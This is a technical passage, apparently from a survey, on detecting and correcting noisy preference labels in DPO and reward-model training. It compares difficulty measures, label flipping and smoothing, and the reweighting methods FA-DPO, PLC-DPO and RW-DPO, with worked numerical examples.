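The remaining signal is the loss itself, and in particular how soon or how well a policy comes to order a pair as labeled. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, study two versions of it. The first is the learned step, the earliest training step after which the implicit reward gap on a pair stays above 0.4:

LS = min { t : Δ at step t′ exceeds 0.4 for all t′ > t }.

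Gao and colleagues adapted their measure from one that Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021) explored in curriculum learning, which presents easier examples to a model before harder ones. The main change is that Gao and colleagues compute it only on pairs outside the training set, so that it doesn't depend on when a pair came up in training.

They tracked 300 test pairs over 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The runs used different random subsets of the training data. The models learned some pairs almost at once and others only after more than 900 steps, in much the same order in every run. Luck is therefore not the main reason why some pairs are learned late. Something about the pairs themselves slows learning, though not necessarily the quality of the responses.

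The learned step requires an evaluation after every update, which is too expensive for a whole dataset. The second version replaces it with the validation loss,

VL = −log σ(Δ),

where Δ is the implicit reward gap from a policy that never trained on the pair. Gao and colleagues split the dataset in half at random, train one policy with DPO on each half, and score each half with the policy trained on the other. They do this three times. That makes six extra policies and three scores per pair, at the cost of about three passes over the full dataset. The average validation loss correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93 for all four models. The whole procedure, including the final training run, takes about eight hours on one H100 GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters.

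This is the two-fold version of held-out scoring, with DPO policies in place of reward models. With a single scorer, ranking pairs by validation loss gives the reverse of ranking them by reward gap. Averaging the loss over several scorers changes the ranking slightly, because the loss changes faster with the gap when the gap is negative than when it is positive. Three scorers that all give a gap of 1 have an average loss of 0.31, while scorers that give 3, 1 and −1 have the same mean gap but an average loss of 0.56. A high validation loss can therefore come from a low gap, disagreement among the scorers, or both.

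Selective DPO, the method built on this measure, drops the pairs with the highest loss and trains on the rest from easy to hard. Using half of the preference dataset UltraFeedback-binarized, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a judge model. A Llama 3 model's win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Training on the same easy pairs in random order worked about as well, so the gain comes from leaving out the hard pairs.

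These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cutoff using earlier runs scored on the same benchmark's prompts, and they note that Selective DPO tends to favor longer responses. With the benchmark's correction for length, the Llama model's gain shrinks from about 10 points to under 7, although the Mistral model still gains 12. The Mistral model also scored only 14.5% on grade-school math problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the low math score to both the missing math pairs and answers in the wrong format.

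### Why hard pairs and mislabeled pairs look alike

The loss depends on a pair only through its gap, so a held-out loss of 2.13 means a gap of −2 whatever the cause. The label may be wrong and the policy's learned pattern right, or the label may be right for a reason that the policy doesn't capture. The label may also be a sincere minority vote.

Tracking a pair's loss during training doesn't settle whether the pair is mislabeled or just hard to learn. Two pairs from the data of Gao and colleagues illustrate this. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of an 8-digit and a 15-digit number, and the chosen response gives the correct total. In the other, the prompt asks for punctuation, the rejected response supplies it, and the chosen response adds a long essay about the scenery. Both pairs start at a loss of 0.69. As the policy learns from other pairs that direct answers are better, its loss on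 the punctuation pair rises, because the label goes against that pattern. The pattern doesn't help with the arithmetic pair, so that loss stays where it is, or drifts up if the wrong answer happens to be in a style that people like. The policy can then reduce either loss only by fitting that particular pair, which happens late, so the two curves have roughly the same shape.

Older work on noisy labels in classification accepted that a high loss could mean either a wrong label or a difficult example. Meta-Weight-Net, as Qu and colleagues summarize it, learns a function that sets an example's weight from its loss, to reduce the influence of noisy or difficult examples without distinguishing between them. A successor, CMW-Net, learns separate functions for different classes, because label errors can be common in one class and rare in another. Comparison pairs have no classes, but the type of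 prompt might serve instead, since a high loss is more likely to reflect difficulty on a math prompt than on a request for punctuation.

Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They sorted a dataset of 7,000 pairs, reputed to have clean labels, by validation loss and flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. If most of those labels had been wrong, training on the flipped versions should have helped. It didn't, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. That conclusion is fair, but flipping a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of the hardest pairs had bad labels, those errors would make up 12% of the whole dataset before the flip and 28% after it. The experiment therefore rules out a mostly mislabeled group, but many of the labels could still be wrong.

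Their second experiment varied model size. With Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, they added pairs from easy to hard and looked for where performance peaked. The smallest model did best with about 64% of the data and the largest with about 81%. Model size doesn't change whether a label is wrong, so the extra pairs that only the larger model could use were probably hard rather than mislabeled. The evidence isn't conclusive, because larger models might also tolerate bad labels better, and the peaks come from curves fitted to scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model. I would still give it more weight than the flipping test.

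The pairs suggest a mixture of difficult comparisons and wrong labels. Gao and colleagues print three examples at each of three difficulty levels. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is a giggling, childish monologue and the chosen one is a plain answer. Around the 60% mark, the labels are right but the tasks need arithmetic or a translation from Japanese into Filipino. At the hard end, two of the three labels look wrong, and one of those two chosen responses has the same gushing style that is rejected in the easy pairs. Nine pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are consistent with difficulty rising first and label errors concentrating among the hardest pairs.

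An outside reward model might help separate hard pairs from mislabeled ones. Gao and colleagues compared validation loss with ArmoRM's reward gaps and GPT-4's ratings. Hard pairs tended to have larger negative gaps, but the distributions for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily, so they concluded that reward gaps are a poor stand-in for difficulty. The two measures may still be useful together. If a strong outside model scores the labeled winner clearly higher but the policy keeps ranking the pair the other way, the pair is more likely hard than mislabeled. If both rank the pair against its label, an error or a minority vote becomes more likely. None of these studies tested that rule.

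### Combining several signals over time

Several signals together might separate causes that no single signal can. MetaPO, as Qu and colleagues describe it, assumes that a pair's value changes during training. It learns each pair's weight from how the reward gap evolves, how much learning fluctuates, and how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The first two signals show what a single reading of the gap can miss. For example, a gap that has climbed steadily from zero to 0.2 reflects a weak preference that the policy is learning, while a gap that has swung between −1 and 1 before reaching 0.2 may mean that similar pairs in the data have opposite labels.

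Li and colleagues use a small network to compute each pair's weight from the current PPLDiff, the current DPO loss, and the entropy of the policy's token predictions, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. To train the network, they make a trial update of the policy with the proposed weights, measure the updated policy's loss on a small set of pairs with clean labels, and adjust the network to reduce this loss.

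With 30% of the Golden HH labels flipped, accuracy was 84.7% using entropy alone, 88.4% using loss alone, 95.8% using PPLDiff alone, and 97.1% using all three. This is some of the clearest evidence on the loss as a detector, because the bad labels are known. The loss works, but considerably worse than perplexity. The abstract of *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* calls the combination essential for overcoming the blind spots of any single measure, which seems strong for a gain of 1.3 points over PPLDiff alone. But random flips are a poor test of that claim, since they don't favor fluent falsehoods or any other particular blind spot. Li and colleagues also report gains on data with natural disagreement, including Chatbot Arena, where loss and entropy have more to add.

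### Scale drift

Unlike estimates from a frozen model, estimates computed from the policy change scale during training, so a threshold that works at one point stops working later.

Part of the growth comes from ordinary training. With a single hard label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a policy that trains longer produces larger gaps in both directions. Down-weighting adds to this. In the worked pair, labels for A outnumber labels for B three to one, and the gap settles at log 3, or 1.10, so each label for B has a gap of −1.10. If a method halves the weight of the labels for B because their gap is negative, the effective ratio becomes six to one and the next fit settles at log 6, or 1.79. The labels for B now have a gap of −1.79, which can lead the method to cut their weight again. At a tenth of their original weight, their gap reaches −3.40, so the same labels look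 about three times as wrong as they did at first.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran into this while building RW-DPO, which estimates a reliability weight for each pair along with the policy. They point out that a fixed threshold on raw gaps flags an ever larger share of the data. Their remedy is to divide every gap by a robust estimate of the standard deviation,

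ŝ = 1.4826 · median |Δᵢ − median(Δ)|, zᵢ = Δᵢ/ŝ.

The median in the formula is how far a typical gap lies from the middle gap. The factor 1.4826 makes ŝ equal to the standard deviation when the gaps follow a bell curve. The zᵢ are not re-centered, so zᵢ = 0 still means the policy has no preference.

Take seven pairs, and suppose that a later fit makes every gap three times as large.

| Gap, first fit | Gap, later fit | z, both fits | z if re-centered on the median |
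|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −3.0 | −1.69 | −2.36 |
| −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.34 | −1.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.01 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.36 | 1.69 |

On the first fit, the median gap and the median absolute deviation are both 0.4, so ŝ is 0.59. On the later fit, ŝ is 1.78. Flagging raw gaps below −0.5 catches one pair on the first fit and two on the later one, while flagging z below −1 catches the same single pair both times. Subtracting the median before dividing by ŝ would also flag the pair at −0.2 on the first fit, and would give a negative z to the pair at 0.2, even though the policy agrees with its label.

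Using the median also limits the effect of extreme gaps. If the first gap were −10 instead of −1, the ordinary standard deviation of the seven gaps would rise from 0.71 to 3.71, making every other disputed label look harmless. The robust version would stay at 0.59. Luo and colleagues note that a related method, PLC-DPO, also standardizes its gaps, using a running mean and standard deviation.

Dividing by one number can only undo growth that affects all pairs alike. If down-weighting lowers the gaps of the disputed pairs while the other gaps stay the same, the disputed pairs' z values keep falling, and the spiral continues more slowly. Standardized gaps also can't be read as log-odds. On the first fit above, a gap of 1.10 would become 1.85, which no longer corresponds to a share of 75%. RW-DPO uses the standardized values only to set the weights and trains the policy on the raw gaps.

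The estimators differ in what they require and in how far their numbers can be trusted at a given moment:

| Estimator | Extra model to train | Does the scorer's training include the pair's label? | Does the estimate move while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap of an ensemble | Ten reward models | Yes, unless the data are split into folds | No |
| Gap of one frozen reward model | One reward model | Yes, unless the data are split into folds | No |
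| Perplexity difference | A surrogate language model, first on about 50 good pairs and then on the surest training pairs | Not in the first round; later, for the pairs added to its training | No, but it changes between rounds beforehand |
| Policy's implicit reward gap | None | Not on the first pass over the data; yes afterwards | Yes, in scale as well as order |
| Implicit gap divided by ŝ | None, but a first full DPO fit | Yes | Yes, though uniform growth cancels |
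| Validation loss | Six policies, each on half the data | No | No |
| Perplexity difference, loss and entropy combined | A small weighting network, with a clean set to train it | Not on the first pass; yes afterwards | Yes |

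## Flipping and softening labels the model disputes

All of these estimators attach a number to each pair without changing its label, but a developer who trusts the number can use it to change the label too. Flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses. Softening replaces the hard label with a target between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for the chosen response.

### When flipping pays

Flipping replaces the pair's loss, −log σ(Δ), with −log σ(−Δ), so training pushes the gap Δ down instead of up. In the example about studying for a test, where the mean gap was −5.86, flipping would make the paragraph of advice the chosen response.

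As with the hardest pairs in Gao and colleagues' work, flipping a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, because flipping also makes the correct labels wrong.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 gives a rough idea of where flipping helps. If GPT-4's labels are taken as correct, flipping the group with the lowest gaps raises the share of correct labels from 0.164 to 0.836, but flipping the group near zero lowers it from 0.544 to 0.456. The cutoff where half the labels are wrong is therefore somewhere below zero, so flipping every pair with a negative gap would flip too many. These were validation pairs. The cutoff may be closer to zero for training pairs, because their gaps already reflect their own labels.

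Wang and colleagues flipped every label in the two lowest tenths of their sorted training set, which had produced reward models worse than chance. New models trained on each flipped tenth had higher validation accuracy. This adds little to the earlier result, because a model that fits the original labels will fit the flipped ones equally well if all its scores change sign. A tenth that gives 40% accuracy as labeled should therefore give about 60% when flipped.

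Flipping a label helps a new model more than a trained one. If a trained model already has a gap of −5.86 on the study pair, the original label pulls with a strength of 0.997 and the flipped label with only 0.003. Nearly all the benefit of flipping then comes from removing the bad label, so dropping the pair would help almost as much. A new model starts with a gap near zero, so the flipped label pulls with a strength of about 0.5 and the model learns from it.

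Flipping also erases honest disagreement. If the ensemble estimates the worked pair's gap correctly, every label for B has a negative gap. Flipping every disputed label then raises A's share of the labels from 0.75 to 1, and no finite gap minimizes the loss. A 55 to 45 split would also become unanimous. Accuracy tests would miss the damage because A still ranks above B, so only a calibration check would reveal it.

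### Softening every label by the same amount

Label smoothing moves a fixed share α of each label to the rejected response. The loss becomes

−[(1−α)·log σ(Δ) + α·log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when σ(Δ) = 1−α, or Δ = log((1−α)/α). With α = 0.1 the best gap is 2.20, and with α = 0.25 it is 1.10. At α = 0.5 the label carries no information, and above that the loss favors the rejected response. Anyone reusing the formula should check which response α belongs to, because reading it the other way round turns a 10% softening into a 90% flip.

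Smoothing stops the gap from growing without limit, which helps on pairs with strong preferences. The earlier model had overfit the top tenth of Wang and colleagues' data. When they used soft labels for those pairs, the training loss could not fall to nearly zero, and validation performance improved significantly.

Label smoothing does much less about wrong labels. It subtracts the same amount from the pull on every pair, which becomes 1 − σ(Δ) − α. With α = 0.1, the pull falls from 0.88 to 0.78 for a pair at a gap of −2 and from 0.12 to 0.02 for a pair at a gap of 2. Smoothing every label therefore increases the relative influence of disputed pairs. In this example, the disputed pair's pull goes from about seven times the agreed pair's to about forty times. Smoothing only the disputed labels avoids this, but it depends on the same estimate that flipping does.

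### The Fudan reward-model runs

Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with four variants trained on the full dataset. The first flipped the labels they had identified as noisy, the second added a margin to every pair, and the third did both. The fourth added a margin to every pair and smoothed the labels of pairs with a negative mean gap. They measured accuracy on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the subset where the two agreed.

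The ordinary model and the margin-only variant did best on the validation set with the original labels. Their accuracy on that set peaked at about 4,500 steps, near the end of the first pass through the data, then declined. On the other two validation sets, it fluctuated considerably. The three variants that flipped or smoothed labels were stable on all three sets and better overall. The group concluded that the ordinary and margin-only models had been fitting noise.

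That reading is plausible, but these tests can't confirm it. A model trained on altered labels should score lower on the original validation labels whether the alterations removed mistakes or a genuine minority taste. GPT-4's labels may favor the altered versions, since the reward models may have inherited some of ChatGPT's preferences. The subset where human and GPT-4 labels agree is the fairest of the three tests, but it leaves out most of the disputed pairs, so it shows only that flipping did no harm on the clear cases.

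The group also used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The drift rose sharply late in training with the ordinary and margin-only reward models, and the perplexity of the outputs fluctuated, while the drift grew steadily with the other three. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the resulting language models improved mainly on harmful prompts.

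### Using the ensemble's probability as the target

Instead of a fixed α, a developer can give each pair its own target, t = σ(μ̂), the ensemble's probability for the labeled choice. The loss is

−[t·log σ(Δ) + (1−t)·log σ(−Δ)].

Its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − t, which is zero when Δ = μ̂. The second model, trained on these targets, therefore minimizes the loss by reproducing the ensemble's mean gap on every pair.

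It does so whatever the annotator chose. Once the ensemble has scored the two responses, suppose that someone swaps chosen and rejected. The mean gap μ̂ becomes −μ̂ and the new model's gap Δ becomes −Δ. Because σ(−μ̂) = 1 − σ(μ̂), the target t becomes 1−t. The loss is now

−[(1−t)·log σ(−Δ) + t·log σ(Δ)],

which is the same expression with its terms in a different order. The second model never sees the human label except through the ensemble. This method amounts to copying ten reward models into one, and the human data influence the copy only as far as they influenced the originals.

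On the worked pair this is exactly right if the ensemble is calibrated. A label for A gives a target of 0.75 for A, and a label for B gives a target of 0.25 for B, which says the same thing. Compare what happens to the average target for A under each treatment:

| Treatment of the labels | Target for A when the label is A | Target for A when the label is B | Average target for A | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
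| Unchanged | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Every label smoothed, α = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Disputed labels smoothed, α = 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.775 | 1.24 |
| Disputed labels flipped | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | None |
| Target set to σ(μ̂) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

The soft target has the same average as the unchanged labels but doesn't vary between annotators, which is useful when each pair has a single label. However, any error in the ensemble carries over into the target. The pair about the singer's address, whose gap of 9.16 is implausibly large as log-odds, gets a target of 0.9999. Averaging the gaps before applying σ also hides disagreement within the ensemble. Two models with gaps of 3 and −1 have a mean gap of 1 and a target of 0.73, but the average of their two probabilities is 0.61.

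A compromise sets the target halfway between the human label and σ(μ̂). On the worked pair, A's target is 0.875 when the label is A and 0.375 when it is B, so the expected target is still 0.75. If the ensemble wrongly estimates the share at 0.90, the expected target rises to 0.825, so the labels remove half the error. The drawback is more noise in each pair's target.

### What one label can reveal

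Even a perfect estimate of the gap wouldn't show reliably which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues work out the limit. They assume that a label is either faithful, meaning that the annotator chose according to the true preference share, or reversed. They also assume that both are equally likely beforehand and that the true gap d is known. The best possible test then errs with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

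In the worked pair, a faithful label favors B 25% of the time, and a reversed label favors A 25% of the time. The best rule is to call a label reversed whenever it favors B, which is wrong 25% of the time whether the label is faithful or reversed. The error rate falls from 27% at a gap of 1 to 12% at 2 and 5% at 3.

Real datasets probably have fewer reversed labels than faithful ones, which makes a flip harder to justify. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, reversed labels for B make up 7.5% of all labels on the worked pair and faithful ones make up 22.5%, so three out of four labels for B are faithful. With a reversal rate ε, a disputed label is more likely reversed than faithful only when the size of the gap exceeds log((1−ε)/ε). This threshold is 2.20 for a rate of 10%, 1.39 for 20% and 0.85 for 30%. A sensible flipping rule therefore needs an estimate of the reversal rate as well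 as a calibrated gap.

Identifying every reversed label is infeasible. Luo and colleagues prove that it requires gaps between responses of the order of log n, where n is the number of pairs. For the 153,000 pairs in the Fudan training set, log n is about 12. At that gap, roughly one person in 160,000 would choose the less preferred response. If a fixed share of the pairs have modest gaps, the probability of classifying every label correctly tends to zero as the dataset grows. Collecting more labels per pair would help, since the limit applies when each pair has only one.

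Several methods published in 2026 estimate how far to trust each label, rather than simply keeping or flipping it, while the policy trains with DPO.

### FA-DPO and a learned flip probability

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own probability of having been flipped, ε. If the policy assigns probability p = σ(Δ) to the labeled choice, the probability of seeing that label is (1−ε)·p + ε·(1−p), and their method, FA-DPO, minimizes

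−log[(1−ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·σ(−Δ)].

This resembles label smoothing, except that the flip probability is inside the logarithm. In the worked pair, A's share of the labels is 0.65 after 20% of them are flipped. FA-DPO with ε = 0.2 has its smallest loss when the policy gives A a probability of 0.75, the true share. Smoothing with α = 0.2 would move the average target for A to 0.59, further from the true share than the 0.65 in the noisy labels.

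The loss also reduces the influence of disputed pairs. It multiplies the ordinary DPO pull on a pair, 1−p, by (1−2ε)p / [(1−2ε)p + ε]. For ε = 0.2, the pull falls from 0.88 to 0.23 for a pair at a gap of −2, and from 0.12 to 0.09 for a pair at a gap of 2. At ε = 0.5 the pull is zero, and above 0.5 it reverses, so the policy learns the opposite of the label.

A logistic regression predicts the flip probability ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. It uses only the averages and absolute differences of these features, which stay the same when the responses are swapped. The predicted ε therefore depends on the kind of pair, for example one with two long responses, and not on whether the policy disputes the label.

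The paper proves that the loss recovers the policy that clean labels would have given if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy's probabilities are already accurate. In a real run, both sets of probabilities start out inaccurate, so neither theorem applies. Training order also matters in practice. On Golden HH with 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 77 to 85% without a warm-up phase and 97 to 99% with one.

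To test the method, Xu and colleagues scored pairs with a randomly initialized logistic model that used the same kinds of features, and flipped the pairs that scored above 0.8. They tuned this model to reach a chosen flip rate. Their own flip model then had to learn the pattern from length features alone. With 40% of Golden HH pairs flipped, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly when trained with FA-DPO, 62.0% with the next-best method, and 58.6% with plain DPO. On UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model ranked 78.9% correctly with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO.

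These flips were unusually easy to predict. The learned flip probability correlated at 0.95 with the average length of the two responses, so a rule that flagged long pairs would probably have found many of them. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the chosen features, the regression can only learn a constant, and FA-DPO only corrects for one overall noise rate. On the full UltraFeedback data with no added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was practically the same as DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%).

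### PLC-DPO and the choice between clean, flipped and tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the policy's dispute with the label directly. They subtract a running mean from the implicit gap and divide by a running standard deviation, which gives a standardized gap z. They then compute three scores:

- clean: z/τ₁, plus a constant
- flipped: −z/τ₁, plus a constant
- tied: −|z|/τ₂, plus a constant.

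The temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ control how sharply the scores change with z. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that sum to 1. The weights mix the ordinary loss −log σ(Δ), the flipped loss −log σ(−Δ), and a tie loss, log(1 + e^|Δ|), which pushes the gap Δ towards zero.

PLC-DPO also limits how much this mixture affects the policy. The first 7% of training is plain DPO. After that, a confidence gate blends the mixture with the DPO loss, giving DPO more weight when the mixture's three weights are more even. With equal constants and temperatures of 1, a pair at z = −2 gets a flipped weight of 0.96. A pair at z = 0 gets three weights of one third, so its confidence is zero and it trains exactly as in plain DPO. The tie loss was meant for such pairs, but it has no effect on them with these settings.

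In the reported runs, the tie state responded only weakly to disagreement. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 on pairs with unanimous annotators, 0.090 on contested pairs and 0.100 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Removing the tie state lowered the average win rate of a small Qwen model from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

Subtracting the running mean also has the drawback that a pair with a positive but below-average gap leans towards flipping. This may be part of why the method overestimates the noise. With 5% of the labels flipped, the average flipped weight was 0.27, and with 30% flipped it was 0.47.

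Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with plain DPO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The gain came from UltraFeedback (60.7%) and Golden HH (74.3%). On two datasets that they describe as comparatively clean, PLC-DPO was level with DPO, at 50.6% and 50.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, judged the responses. As a check, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge some of them. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO won 76.9% of comparisons according to Skywork and 61.3% according to Claude. Both judges found a gain, but its size clearly depends on the judge.

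### RW-DPO and the reliability weight

Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the policy trains on the label as in ordinary DPO, at w = 0.5 the label has no influence, and at w = 0 the policy trains on the reversed label. The loss is the same as FA-DPO's with w = 1−ε, but no regression on features ties the weights together, so each pair's weight is free. Without some other constraint, training could lower the weight of any pair whose label the model assigns a low probability.

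A penalty prevents this. The penalty is zero at w = 1, and lowering w a little raises it enough that mild disagreement leaves the label unchanged. Beyond a certain point the penalty stops growing, so a strong contradiction can push w to 0. The method lowers the weight only when z, here the gap divided by the robust standard deviation ŝ, is below a cutoff −c. For their language-model runs, Luo and colleagues used c = 0.85 and a setting that rules out reversal. By their formulas, the weight is then about 0.90 for z = −1 and 0.64 for z = −2, and it never goes below 0.54.

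A weight of 0.64 has a large effect on training. If ŝ is 1, a pair at a gap of −2 pulls with a strength of 0.07 instead of 0.88. RW-DPO nearly ignores strongly disputed labels in this setting, but it never flips them.

Luo and colleagues also ran simulations with a linear model and known flips, where the method was much more precise. When only pairs with clear preferences were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, while PLC-DPO flagged 99% and 15%. About a third of PLC-DPO's flags were correct, compared with 91% of RW-DPO's. Even in these simulations, tuning on clean validation data mostly led RW-DPO to lower weights instead of reversing labels, because reversing a few correct labels hurt more than reversing flipped ones helped. With settings that favored reversal, RW-DPO reversed 27 to 85% of the flipped labels, depending on how clear the preferences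 were, and 98 to 99% of its reversals were correct.

### Where the corrections landed

Luo and colleagues then tested the methods on a language model. With each method, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, already fine-tuned on dialogue, using LoRA and two passes over 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random and ran each setting with three seeds. They chose the cutoff c from three candidates on one of these runs and kept it fixed for the rest. They then used the Skywork model to compare each policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by plain DPO on unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two are equally good.

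The baselines included cDPO, which is DPO with fixed label smoothing, and rDPO, which adjusts the loss so that random flips at a known rate cancel out on average. Both received the true flip rate.

| | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Win rate, cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Win rate, rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
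| Win rate, PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Win rate, RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Share of PLC-DPO's correction on flipped pairs | – | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Share of RW-DPO's correction on flipped pairs | – | 26 | 43 | 51 |

Fixed smoothing did worse than no correction, as its effect on the pulls would suggest. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO kept their win rates as the noise grew, and at every flip rate the judge preferred their policies to the policy trained with DPO on clean labels.

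The last two rows make it hard to credit the gain to repaired labels. Luo and colleagues had made the flips, so they could check where each method placed its correction, the weight it gave to the reversed label. PLC-DPO's correction averaged 10 to 12% per pair and fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO's averaged only 3 to 5% per pair but fell on flipped pairs 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as chance. Yet the two methods had almost the same average win rate on flipped data, 54.0 and 54.1. Even RW-DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones. At a flip rate of 10%, three out of four of the pairs it down-weighted had not been flipped.

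In contrast, Cho and colleagues reported that with 20% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO's average flipped weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Timing may explain much of the conflict. Cho and colleagues collected the weights during a single pass, when the policy had mostly not yet trained on the pair. Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the final policy, which had trained on every wrong label twice. For RW-DPO, their own method, they used weights from the second pass, after the policy had trained on each label once, so the comparison somewhat favors RW-DPO. They also counted the effect of the confidence gate, which the 73% leaves out.

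PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both beat DPO by about the same amount on unflipped data, and timing doesn't explain why. After one pass over unflipped labels, they already had win rates of 48.5% and 48.8% against the two-pass DPO policy, while one-pass DPO had 37.8%. They may move the policy further in the same number of steps because they remove much of the opposing updates from pairs that the policy orders differently from their labels.

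Another possible explanation is that weakening labels the judge disagrees with steers the policy towards the judge's preferences, whether or not those labels are wrong. The judge, a Skywork model, disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and PLC-DPO's flipped weight predicted fairly well which ones. Accuracy on held-out labels moved in the opposite direction from win rate. At a flip rate of 30%, DPO ranked 65.3% of clean test pairs as labeled, compared with 61.0% for PLC-DPO and 61.2% for RW-DPO. Across all the flipped datasets, cDPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate.

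## Reweighting and dropping pairs

A developer who doubts a label can keep it and give the pair less influence. A pair weight w multiplies the pair's loss, which becomes −w·log σ(Δ), and so multiplies its gradient too. Dropping a pair means setting w = 0. Reweighting can move the gap as far as flipping can, even though it changes no labels.

### What a weight does to the gap

Let q be the share of labels that favor A on the worked pair, and let Δ be A's lead over B. Give every label for A the weight w_A and every label for B the weight w_B. The average loss is

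−[q·w_A·log σ(Δ) + (1−q)·w_B·log σ(−Δ)].

Labels for A pull the lead up with a force of q·w_A·(1−σ(Δ)), and labels for B pull it down with a force of (1−q)·w_B·σ(Δ). The two forces balance when σ(Δ)/(1−σ(Δ)), which equals e^Δ, is q·w_A/((1−q)·w_B). Taking logs gives the result that Qu and colleagues derive:

Δ = log(q/(1−q)) + log(w_A/w_B).

The gap depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A weight that doesn't depend on which response the annotator picked, such as one based on prompt length, has w_A = w_B. The gap then stays at 1.10 whether the weight is 0.1 or 10.

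Such a weight still affects training, because all pairs share the network's parameters. When the model can't fit every pair, it fits those with larger weights more closely. Suppose a model can't distinguish the worked pair from a pair on which people split 55 to 45, and so gives both the same gap. With equal weights, the gap settles at 0.62, the log-odds of the average share, 0.65. Tripling the weight of the worked pair raises the weighted average share to 0.70 and the gap to 0.85.

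A weight that depends on the label's direction changes which gap minimizes the loss. Dropping every label for B sets w_B to zero, and then no finite gap minimizes the loss, just as if those labels had been flipped to A.

With the right weights, the second term can cancel noise. Randomly flipping 20% of labels reduces the worked pair's gap from 1.10 to 0.62, and giving labels for A 1.62 times the weight of labels for B restores it. Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, tuning the weights on clean data would find this ratio. The clean log-odds are unknown in real datasets, so most methods use a model's gap instead.

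### Weights that rise with agreement

The simplest substitute is w = σ(aΔ), where Δ is now the policy's gap in favor of the labeled choice and a sets how steeply the weight rises. On the worked pair, labels for A get the weight σ(aΔ) and labels for B get σ(−aΔ). The ratio of the two is e^(aΔ), so the optimum has to satisfy Δ = log(q/(1−q)) + aΔ. For a below 1, that gives

Δ = log(q/(1−q)) / (1−a).

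| a | Gap on the worked pair | Implied share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 4.39 | 0.99 |
| 1 | No finite value | 1 |

If the policy is refitted each time the weights change, the gap at a = 0.5 rises from 1.10 to 1.65, 1.92 and 2.06, and levels off at 2.20. At a = 1, every refit adds another 1.10. This is the scale drift that Luo and colleagues ran into with RW-DPO. Above a = 1, the starting point also matters. With a = 2, a policy that begins with a gap below −1.10 moves towards B without limit, even though three in four labels favor A.

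The case a = 1 also shows why these weights resist noise. The pull becomes σ(Δ)·(1−σ(Δ)), which is the derivative of σ(Δ), so training maximizes the average probability of the labeled choice instead of the average log-probability. The best policy under that objective assigns probability 1 to whatever the majority chose. Random flips affecting fewer than half the labels don't change the majority, so they don't change this policy. However, the policy is also the same whether the preference is strong or weak.

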